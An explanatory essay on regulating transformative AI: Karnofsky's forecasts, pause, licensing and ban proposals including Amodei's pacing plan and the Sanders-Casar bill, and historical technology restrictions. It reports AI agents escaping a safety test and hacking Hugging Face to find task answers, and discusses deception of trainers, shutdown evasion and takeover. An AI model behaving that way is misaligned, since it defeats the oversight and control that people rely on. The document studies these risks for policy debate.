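# Blocking Transformative AI by Regulation: Whether Society Could, and Whether It Should, if This Is the Most Important Century

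## Transformative AI and the claim that this is the most important century

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Some people who expect it within decades conclude that this century may be the most important in human history, because decisions about such AI could shape everything that comes afterwards. Forecasters usually focus on when the technology will arrive, and less on the possibility that a society could foresee it and decide not to build it.

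In 2021, Holden Karnofsky made the case for the "most important century" in a series of that name on his blog, Cold Takes. He had co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities backed by good evidence, and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose staff wrote many of the technical reports the series draws on.

### What would count as transformative

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky defines transformative AI as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". His examples of such changes are the emergence of humans, the agricultural revolution and the industrial revolution. The definition depends only on the AI's consequences, so it is more useful to a historian than to a legislator. A law has to specify in advance what it covers, and nobody can tell by inspecting a newly trained model whether it will transform the economy.

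To make his argument more concrete, Karnofsky describes one kind of AI that he thinks would be transformative, which would automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He calls it PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. PASTA could be one system or many working together. It need not be "artificial general intelligence", the usual term for AI that matches people across the full range of tasks.

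Karnofsky imagines transformative AI being built by training AIs to do research much as AlphaZero was trained to play chess. The programmers of Deep Blue, an earlier chess computer, wrote rules for judging a position, such as nine points for the opponent's queen. AlphaZero relied largely on machine learning, which replaces most such instructions with practice. It began with random moves, played against itself, and after each game adjusted the connections in an artificial neural network, until the network could predict which side was likely to win. In Karnofsky's research scenario, some AIs would learn to write papers or design experiments, others would learn to spot errors in them, and "manager" AIs would divide up the work.

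He expects many commercial systems, each with its own source of revenue, whose combined abilities one day cover all the research work that used to need a person, rather than a single project with PASTA as its goal. This would make PASTA harder to forbid, since there may be no laboratory that sets out to build it and no obvious last step.

### From automated research to lock-in

The argument that PASTA would make this the most important century goes as follows.

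1. For most of history, growth fed on itself. More resources supported more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas produced more resources. In Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, his own short summary, Karnofsky dates the break in this loop to a couple of hundred years ago, when extra resources began to make people richer instead of more numerous.
2. PASTA would mend the loop. Extra resources would buy more AI researchers, which would produce more ideas, including ideas for cheaper and better AI researchers. The computers of 2021 helped with research, but they could not do all of it, so the slow growth in the number of people still set the pace.
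3. Growth would then explode. If one feeds the full automation of innovation into standard growth models, productivity goes to infinity this century. Karnofsky takes infinity to mean the fastest growth possible before physical limits bite.
4. The explosion would lead quickly to a civilisation able to spread through the galaxy and to last for billions of years. Its members might be "digital people", computer simulations of persons that Karnofsky expects to be conscious, or AI systems with aims of their own.
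5. Whoever holds power early on might fix the character of that civilisation for good, which is what Karnofsky means by lock-in. Emperors have wanted as much and failed: they died, new generations replaced the old, nobody could watch a whole population, and bad weather or shortages upset their plans. Advanced technology could remove each of these obstacles. A society that ran on computers could even reset itself whenever a forbidden change began. Rivalry between societies is the source of change that Karnofsky thinks technology is least likely to remove.

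Explosive growth is probably the hardest of these steps to believe, and part of Karnofsky's reply is that ordinary growth is strange too. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size, while the galaxy probably holds fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms. So the growth of the last two centuries has to end eventually, in stagnation, in collapse or in a burst that reaches the limits sooner (at 100% a year, within about 250 years). This arithmetic shows that the present is unusual, but Karnofsky's case that a burst is the most likely ending relies instead on the growth models and on a disputed reading of economic history.

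"Most important" can also refer to either of two claims. The weaker claim is that this century is humanity's last chance to shape the transition to a world no longer run by humans as we know them. The stronger claim adds lock-in, which would make this the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky gives the weaker claim at least a 50% chance and the stronger at least 25%, both conditional on something like PASTA arriving this century. He considers lock-in one of the less developed parts of the argument and thinks most of the thesis holds without it.

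### The forecast of 2021

In Cold Takes' *Are We "Trending Toward" Transformative AI?*, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Multiplying the last figure by the chances just given puts the weaker claim at about one in three or better and the stronger at about one in six or better. Both results combine rough estimates, but they show that Karnofsky was describing a serious possibility and not a certainty.

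He compared his odds with several other estimates. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had based hers on the size of animal brains, Grace and colleagues had published a survey of 352 AI researchers in 2017, and another Open Philanthropy report had used little more than how long, and on what scale, people had been trying to build such AI.

| Estimate | By 2036 | By about 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
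| Karnofsky's own | over 10% | about 50% | about two thirds |
| Cotra's "biological anchors" | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Length and scale of effort alone | 8% | 13% | 20% |

The survey deserves little weight. Its respondents gave a median date of about 2061 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. A subset who were asked a slightly different question gave a date of about 2138 for the automation of all occupations, although that should follow soon after such machines exist. Karnofsky concluded that the respondents had not thought very hard. He relied most on Cotra's report, which came from his own organisation but had gone through outside review.

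Cotra estimated the cost of training a model ten times the size of a human brain on the hardest tasks that people do. For 2021, the estimate was about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra then projected cheaper computing, better software and budgets growing to a trillion dollars or more, to find the year when the budget would cover the cost.

Progress in AI depends on compute, algorithms and data, all of which appear in some form in this calculation. Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model, and a bigger model or more training needs more of it. Algorithms are the methods by which a model learns, and a better method achieves the same performance with less compute. Data are the examples a model learns from. For a task such as writing a scientific paper, getting data can mean finding a way to let the model attempt the work a huge number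 of times and scoring each attempt. Cotra's method treats compute as the bottleneck. Karnofsky concedes that trouble with data could delay transformative AI well past the projected dates, and that a breakthrough in algorithms could bring it much sooner.

Karnofsky's odds for 2036 date from 2021 and should not be treated as a current estimate. When he gave them, GPT-3 was among the largest models in existence. It was slightly smaller than a mouse brain on Cotra's scale, and he compared its output to the speech of someone who thinks about each word for no more than a second. The models of late 2026 far exceed that description. Even in 2021, he could sympathise with someone who put the odds at 40 or 50%.

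### Misalignment and loss of control

Karnofsky's greatest worry about transformative AI is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. This could happen because training strengthens whatever gets good results, without letting developers choose the aims behind those results or see them afterwards. AlphaZero, for example, contains a vast set of numbers, not readable rules such as "protect the queen".

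Karnofsky gives the example of a system that gets a reward whenever its work brings more electric power under its control, because new technology and profit often have that effect. The system might end up pursuing electric power for its own sake, and its makers might notice no difference until it had become quite powerful. Similarly, natural selection shaped humans to pass on their genes, but many care more about status or enjoyment. Karnofsky also points out in Cold Takes' *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)* that trainers who are wrong about a question will reward a system for the wrong answer, and so unintentionally train it to deceive them.

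Loss of control means that misaligned AI acts in ways that people can no longer stop or correct. The AI would need power as well as wrong aims, but it could gain that power without superhuman intelligence. Karnofsky argues that AI systems of roughly human ability that worked throughout the economy and could copy themselves could come to outnumber people or control more resources. He leaves open whether they would then kill people or merely keep them out of the way.

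He thinks disaster is likely if developers press ahead without specific countermeasures. Others who have studied the matter disagree widely. Cold Takes reports an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some put the chance that alignment failures would drastically worsen the future below 5%, others put it above 95%, and the rest gave answers across almost the whole range in between. A government that consulted these specialists would not get an agreed estimate of the risk.

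### What the forecast assumes about society

Karnofsky considers something like PASTA in a sense inevitable, "assuming continued advances in society and computing". That assumption would not hold under an effective ban. The main quantities in Cotra's calculation also leave out law, and spending on a single model rises because laboratories can afford it and no government forbids it. The two-thirds figure is therefore best read as a forecast that assumes society lets development continue, and it is little help in estimating the odds if society tries to stop it.

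In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky considers regulation as one possible obstacle to his forecast. He imagines AI that automates 99% of research while the last 1% holds up all the rest, and one of his examples is AI that can run experiments but cannot get regulatory clearance for them. He accepts that such a small gap could matter a great deal, but he replies that the explosion might need only a few activities. If AI systems could keep improving computers, solar panels, robots and space probes, the feedback loop could continue without the rest of the economy. If he is right, rules at the point of use, such as the approval of new medicines, could hold back many of the benefits of AI without stopping the explosion. A rule meant to prevent transformative AI would have to apply to the training of the models, or to the chips and energy used for training.

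Karnofsky also lists social refusal among the reasons humanity might never settle the galaxy, since people who don't want to settle it might block those who do. He is writing there about space, not AI, and he gives no separate number for this possibility.

Karnofsky considers slowing AI development when he turns from prediction to advice. Cold Takes' *How to make the best of the most important century?* contrasts a "caution" frame with a "competition" frame. Under the caution frame, he suggests discouraging governments and investors from putting large sums into AI research, which would leave more time to work on misalignment and build trust between states. The outcome he ranks best is a world coordinated enough to delay every irreversible step. In the later Cold Takes overview, he adds that any single company or government has an incentive to hurry, but that agreements or regulation "could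 help everyone move more slowly". However, he says he does not know whether anyone could enforce deals between countries to share resources and territory instead of racing for them.

That leaves the questions of whether society could block transformative AI and whether it should. The first depends on how societies have treated other technologies, on politics and money, on rivalry between states, and on whether anyone can check that a rule is being kept. The second depends on the benefits and harms of delay. A person can consistently think a ban would be wise but unworkable, or workable but a mistake. Still, nobody can judge whether to try a ban without some view of how well it would work, because a ban that only the careful obey could be worse than none.

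## What blocking AI can mean: slowdown, pause, licensing and ban

People who call for a "slowdown", a "pause" or a "ban" often use the words loosely, and a proposal's title may not accurately describe what it would do. Most proposals from politicians and companies so far can be classed as a slowdown, a pause, licensing or a ban.

- *Slowdown*: development continues, but at a deliberately lower rate.
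- *Pause*: development stops, and the people who impose the stop mean to end it, either on a date or when some condition holds.
- *Conditional approval*, often called licensing: the law forbids each next step until an independent body finds it safe enough.
- *Ban*: the law prohibits something and has no planned end.

A rule blocks transformative AI if, while in force, it prevents anyone from building it. A ban or a pause can do this if it covers the right activities. Conditional approval blocks transformative AI until some developer meets the standard, which could take a few months or never happen. A slowdown delays transformative AI but does not block it.

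Two rules of the same kind can differ a great deal, so comparing them requires knowing what each one stops, whom it binds, how long it lasts and what ends it.

A rule can apply to training new models, deploying them, researching better methods, or the chips and data centres that AI runs on. Deployment includes both releasing a model to customers and using it inside the company that built it. A rule that covered only release would do little to block the kind of AI Karnofsky describes, because a company could use an unreleased model to automate research.

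Rules on training also have gaps. Karnofsky's essay *We're Not Ready* considers a temporary ban on large training runs that leaves companies free to improve existing models, find better algorithms and build up their hardware. After such a ban ended, progress might be much faster than it would have been without the ban.

A rule on data centres is even more indirect. In March 2026 U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt the construction and upgrading of new AI data centres but let companies go on training models in the ones they already have. It would therefore pause building and probably slow AI itself. The bill sets no length for the moratorium. According to the text printed in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, it would last until Congress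 passed a comprehensive AI law that expressly ended it.

### Restraint by one actor and by many

In an essay on what he calls "capability restraint", Joe Carlsmith separates restraint that one developer or country can exercise alone from restraint that depends on several of them. Carlsmith works at the AI developer Anthropic but writes in his own name.

An actor working alone has two main options. If it is ahead, it can "burn a lead" by using its head start for safety work while its rivals catch up. It can also drop out of the race by slowing or stopping, even though it will fall behind. It might do this because it refuses to be the one that risks destroying humanity, even if someone else will take that risk anyway. It can still publish safety research that others could use.

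Neither option requires anyone else's consent or gives a central authority much new power. However, a leading developer that slows down can delay the frontier only by the length of its lead. When a cautious company drops out, the remaining companies pose the same danger as before. Restraint by one actor can therefore slow the frontier a little, but it can block transformative AI only if nobody else is able to build it.

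Under collective restraint, several actors slow down because they have agreed to or because an outside authority makes them. Carlsmith is more hopeful about national regulation than about international agreements, since one of a state's ordinary jobs is to solve coordination problems that private companies won't solve themselves. He thinks it reasonable to ask AI companies for safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. He also thinks it reasonable to make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that the standards are met, which would be conditional approval. No body has comparable authority over states, and Carlsmith doubts that creating one would be desirable even if it lowered the risk from AI.

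### Forbidding steps and approving them

Carlsmith also distinguishes "red-lighting" (forbidding dangerous steps) from "greenlighting" (approving steps once they are safe enough). The simplest regimes only red-light, shutting down nearly all AI development and leaving the question of restarting it for later. One example is the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt.

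There is a serious case for this simplicity. People who think alignment research on current kinds of AI is nearly hopeless, or who fear it will produce breakthroughs in capability, have little reason to allow for it. Anything subtler may also be too complicated to do worldwide, at least at first. Carlsmith replies that a halt would be hard to sustain for decades, so the years it gains should go into research on real systems. He also thinks governments are less likely to adopt a regime with no plan for approving anything.

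His own preference resembles a "responsible scaling policy", a company commitment to adopt stronger safeguards at each new level of AI capability. The restraint would apply again at every level, whereas a single pause would allow some safety progress and then end, with the race resuming as before. The standard could also change with circumstances. For example, regulators might accept a somewhat higher risk from approved projects if unapproved ones were catching up.

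A regime could also steer development towards some kinds of AI and away from others. Carlsmith cites a 2025 proposal by Anthony Aguirre to build "tool AI" instead of systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability. Carlsmith suspects that this would sacrifice more of the benefits than Aguirre hopes. A rule against any single system with all three properties might also fail to prevent PASTA, since PASTA need not be a single system.

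Finally, a government can build the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt AI development, which does not in itself restrict AI. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes" and thinks the case for it is especially strong. A witness before Canadian parliamentarians similarly argued, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that building an "off-switch" would not mean shutting down all AI development. People who disagree about whether to use this capacity could still agree to create it.

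### The six-month pause of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter that made "pause" a familiar word in debates about AI. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories did not act quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) reproduces the letter's central passage.

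The letter was narrower than its reputation suggests. It did not call for withdrawing existing models or for restricting chips or research on better methods. The end of the proposed pause was also less definite than "six-month pause" implies, because six months was a minimum and the passage gives no test for deciding when to resume. The passage also does not define "more powerful".

The pause did not happen, as Marketplace's *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?* noted about seven months later. The signatories had asked for collective restraint, but the letter could not bring it about, and each laboratory could reasonably expect the others to carry on.

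### Amodei's proposals: from testing to pacing

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. His position changed considerably during 2026.

Earlier that year, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the United States regulate AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Models trained with more than a set amount of compute would have to be tested by a government agency or by government-authorised private organisations. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a model's deployment, but only because of those four risks and with safeguards against political favouritism.

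This is conditional approval, and the essay applies it mainly to release. A company could train a model and learn what it can do before the government had a chance to refuse. That may be adequate for an aircraft, which is unlikely to hurt the public before it flies, but it is less adequate for a model that can speed up AI research inside the company before release. Amodei acknowledged that the most powerful systems might soon resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aircraft, and that they would then need stricter rules.

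By September, Amodei had gone further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents got out of a closed safety test and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the task they had been set. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

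The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, continuing access much like that of an employee. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess both finished models and the way the company trains them. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
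2. *Coordination among democracies.* Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support.
3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei said that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He hoped for perhaps an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, so the plan is a slowdown. The evaluators let outsiders see whether a company is keeping a promise to go slower. They do not slow anything themselves, and their work is of little use until a company has made such a promise.

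In November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Yet the outline goes further than his earlier proposals. Amodei now wants the government to be able to block internal training and use as well as commercial release, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. The limit could, for example, be a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build its successors. The law would also moderate the pace of the whole industry.

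A government that can refuse to allow a training run can block transformative AI, though Amodei prefers not to call the result a pause. How often it would refuse depends on what counts as an "unacceptable risk", and the outline leaves that definition to a later administrative process.

Anthropic has meanwhile introduced some delays on its own. It waits 14 days after training each model before using it for research on more capable ones, and it postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. In Carlsmith's terms, this is burning a lead, if Anthropic is ahead. These delays are short. A two-week wait only slightly lengthens the cycle of a company that trains a new frontier model every few months.

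Critics have mostly attacked the plan's design, especially its reliance on the companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere. But Amodei's precedent for embedded evaluators is bank supervisors, and Karpf objects that they are in the banks only because the government requires it. Evaluators without that backing would find it hard to resist the company. If Anthropic's funders paid them as much as its engineers earn, they would depend on the people they were checking, and if they earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the failed energy company Enron.

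This objection is strong against a voluntary scheme but weaker against the November outline, in which the law would require access for evaluators and Amodei himself warns against trusting self-regulation as a complete solution. However, a legal right of access does not settle who pays the evaluators or where they work next, and the scheme's usefulness may depend on both.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed two parts of the November outline: states could still pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He disagrees more deeply with Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front of the field and drawing competitors towards better safety practices. He thinks the company's best practices are still far from adequate and that its presence at the front encourages others to race. The general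 response has been mixed. Karpf reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay, while Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced a much stricter bill in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, contains a ban, a pause and a system of conditional approval.

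The ban applies to "artificial superintelligence". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines the term in two ways. A system counts if it shows, or could easily be modified to show, capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government.

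The pause applies more broadly, to "advanced AI development". It would end once a new cabinet-level department was running and had set rules and procedures for reviewing models. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before deploying it publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also monitor frontier systems and supervise both the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

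A company that broke the bill's rules would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would apply to people and companies subject to American law, and it would direct the government to seek agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

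The combination has put off some people who agree with much of it. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and can imagine a temporary pause of several years, but he opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but, according to Roll Call, asked for "a more measured approach". Casar answers those who prefer voluntary commitments that no other industry gets to set rules according to its own tolerance for risk.

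### An approval rule that nobody can satisfy

A law could require approval for each new frontier model and set a standard that no developer can meet. Until one can, the law has the same effect as a ban. Whether it really is a ban depends on why no developer can meet the standard.

A conditional rule may set a demanding standard that research could eventually meet. Requiring that evaluators be able to detect deliberate deception might be an example. Such a rule gives developers a reason to do the research, which a ban does not. Another rule may demand something no evidence could establish, such as proof that a system will never cause serious harm in any circumstances, and its approval procedure is then only for show. An intermediate case is a rule that sets an achievable standard but forbids the experiments needed to meet it. Carlsmith's point about leaving room for safety research matters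 here, because without that room a conditional rule can become a ban that nobody decided on.

Whoever proposes an approval rule should be able to say which findings would lead to approval and whether anyone could lawfully produce them. If they can answer neither question, the rule is more accurately called a ban.

Some proposals are hard to classify as a pause or a ban. The Sanders draft that reproduces the 2023 letter also cites a later call by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". This is formally a pause, because it would end once those conditions were met. But specialists disagree so widely about the risk that a consensus could be decades away. Carlsmith thinks standards of this kind can be a mistake even under ideal coordination,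 since delay has downsides of its own that the decision to resume should take into account.

Institutions can also fail to act. The Sanders-Casar pause ends only when the new department is working and has issued its rules, so Congress could make the pause permanent by never funding the department. Matthew Barnett's essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that there is a considerable chance of an indefinite de facto ban. That risk gives cautious legislators a reason to include a deadline for the regulator, or a date on which the pause lapses unless they renew it. With a lapse date, however, development could resume before it is any safer.

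### Whether the bill already covers today's models

Del Schlangen's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (Reason, November 2026) argues that the Sanders-Casar bill would outlaw systems that frontier laboratories already have. Reason is a libertarian magazine that generally opposes new federal departments, but the argument rests on the bill's wording.

The main definition of "superintelligence" is already broad because it includes AI that only matches human beings across a broad range of tasks. People usually reserve the word for AI that far exceeds human beings at nearly all intellectual work. The sponsors have not been consistent, since Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders' office about systems that "surpass human intelligence". The difference between "match" and "surpass" matters when,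 as Amodei wrote in November, AI is overtaking human capabilities "in domain after domain".

Schlangen relies mostly on a different clause of the bill, which forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six of these, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. In their press release, the sponsors asserted that today's models can do both. METR had also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

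A supporter might answer that "automate" should mean automating the whole research process, which still involves people. That reading is possible, but it would not change the words "greatly accelerate" or the press release. A supporter might also say that a company could perhaps retrain an offending model instead of losing it, since the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Retraining could work for hacking, but it is less promising for AI research, because a model's skill at writing and testing software is what makes it useful to people who build AI. The ban on possession also leaves it unclear what a company could lawfully do with the model until those capabilities were removed.

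It is better to accept the bill's breadth and defend it. Schlangen objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, but regulators of aircraft and medicines also act before harm occurs. If PASTA may emerge from ordinary commercial systems with no obvious last step, a law that applies only once superintelligence appears will come too late, so legislators have to pick an earlier sign. The capacity to automate AI research is a sensible choice because it is close to the core of what Karnofsky fears. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he hopes the technology will bring medical breakthroughs.

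From the wording quoted, Schlangen seems to be right that the bill covers current frontier models. That doesn't show the bill is unwise, but it means its supporters are asking for a restriction, backed by prison terms, on AI that companies already use, and they should defend it as that. They could also narrow the text by tying each trait to a measurable test. Casar has talked of a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, but when asked how it would work, he pointed to the existing bill, which uses the term once and doesn't define it.

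The table places each proposal on the four questions, with the two parts of the Sanders-Casar bill in separate rows.

| Proposal | Kind | What it stops | Whom it binds | How long it lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Pause | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories, by choice or by government order | At least six months | No stated test |
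| Later superintelligence statement | Pause, under the name of a prohibition | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | Open-ended | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Data-centre moratorium bill, March 2026 | Pause in building; slowdown for AI | New AI data centres and their upgrading | Builders in the United States | Open-ended | A law that expressly ends it |
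| Amodei's testing proposal, 2026 | Conditional approval | Deployment of models that pose unacceptable risks | Developers of models above a compute threshold | Standing rule | For each model, acceptable results on four risks |
| Amodei's pacing plan, September 2026 | Slowdown | Nothing outright; it limits the rate of progress | Anthropic first, then companies in democracies, then other countries if possible | Not fixed; perhaps a year or two gained | No stated end |
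| Amodei's outline for a law, November 2026 | Slowdown with conditional approval | Risky training, internal use or release; early use of new models to build better ones | Frontier companies | Standing rule | For each model, government clearance and the end of any waiting period |
| Sanders-Casar bill: superintelligence and precursor traits | Ban | Development, possession, funding and deployment | Everyone under U.S. law | Permanent | No planned end |
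| Sanders-Casar bill: other advanced AI | Pause, then conditional approval | Development at first; later, public deployment without approval | Everyone under U.S. law | Open-ended | A working department with rules, then approval of each system |

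## Is AI development inevitable? Technologies that societies refused or delayed

Many people who build or regulate AI think no law could stop it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the New York Times in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". The journalist Garrison Lovely disputes this view in The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025). *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of U.S. Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, quotes William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia telling senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, also thought attempts to pause AI were unfeasible.

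The argument behind this view goes roughly as follows.

1. If a technology is feasible and gives a large advantage to whoever has it, someone will build it.
2. Transformative AI is feasible and would give such an advantage.
3. So someone will build transformative AI, whatever any society decides.

The fullest recent defence of inevitability comes from Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*. They work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. Their main evidence is that different people often invent the same thing independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult both discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886, an ocean apart. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical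 telephones on the same day in 1876. Whole societies converge too. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency and the number zero.

But nobody was trying to stop these inventions. The examples show that removing one inventor makes little difference when another is close behind, but a law can apply to both. Even without a law, useful inventions have often come late. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, when bacterial illnesses were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year, but nobody made a serious effort to develop a drug from it until 1939. In AI, the length of the delay has varied. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the compute for a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before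 OpenAI trained it. According to Lovely, the compute for the much weaker GPT-2 had existed for more than a decade before OpenAI trained the model.

The prohibitions that failed are better evidence for Barnett and colleagues' argument. In the early 19th century Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, and its controls collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Both governments were trying to contain information, which is easy to copy, and a trained AI model is also information.

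### Six restricted technologies

*Recombinant DNA.* In 1974 the biologists who had just learned to splice DNA halted some of their experiments because they feared new hazards. They met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on safety rules before resuming, as Thierry (2026) recounts in a social media thread. The rules still prohibited certain experiments. The pause was short and led to something like conditional approval, and genetic engineering later became a large industry. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can stop voluntarily while they work out precautions, but nobody there was trying to give up the technology.

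*Human reproductive cloning.* After scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, dozens of countries banned cloning people, and mainstream researchers treated it as off-limits. Thirty years later there is still no credible report of a cloned human. The objections were mainly ethical, and Grace stresses that countries with different cultures reached similar rules without an explicit agreement. Barnett and colleagues accept that cloning looks like a real counterexample, but reply that it would take many decades to bring a competitive advantage, since a country that cloned its best scientists would have to wait for the clones to grow up. That seems right, and it makes cloning a weak test of whether societies would refuse a technology that brings a quick advantage.

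*Heritable gene editing.* Laws and professional norms also discourage editing the genes of embryos in ways that their descendants would inherit. These restrictions have faced a serious test only since the 2010s, when the CRISPR technique made editing far easier. One researcher in China used it to create gene-edited babies anyway. The authorities imprisoned him, and the restrictions survived.

*Civilian nuclear power* is a harder test because its economic value was obvious. In 1973 the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear plants would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but their share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. No American reactor whose construction began after 1978 came into service until 2023. Jeffrey Heninger's *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* attributes this to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which tightened its rules until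 new plants were uneconomic. The paper was published by AI Impacts, a research group founded by Grace that studies the future of AI.

Nuclear power also shows how a restriction can reinforce itself. Until about 1970, each doubling of total nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. Then regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely, and high costs discouraged further building. The effects went beyond the United States, and Heninger finds that countries building reactors today still rely on designs from before 1970. However, Barnett and colleagues point out that coal, gas and hydroelectric plants could generate electricity for a similar price.

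*Supersonic airliners.* Congress cut the funding for an American supersonic airliner in 1971. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973 because surveys showed public concern about noise. The ban has lasted 53 years, but in June 2026 the FAA proposed to replace it with a noise standard. *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban* (Daleo, 2026) reports that a White House order requires the agency to finish the standards by mid-2027. The ban did not stop Britain and France from building Concorde, which crossed the Atlantic for almost three decades, but it closed a large market to an aircraft that might have struggled to make money anyway.

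The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, producing and stockpiling them. No country openly has a programme today, and the convention and a strong taboo have probably kept some states from trying to build these weapons. But the Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly went on developing them, and the convention had no inspection system that might have caught it. Grace also wonders whether biological weapons are useful enough to tempt many states. If they aren't, this case is weaker evidence that societies can refuse a technology they want.

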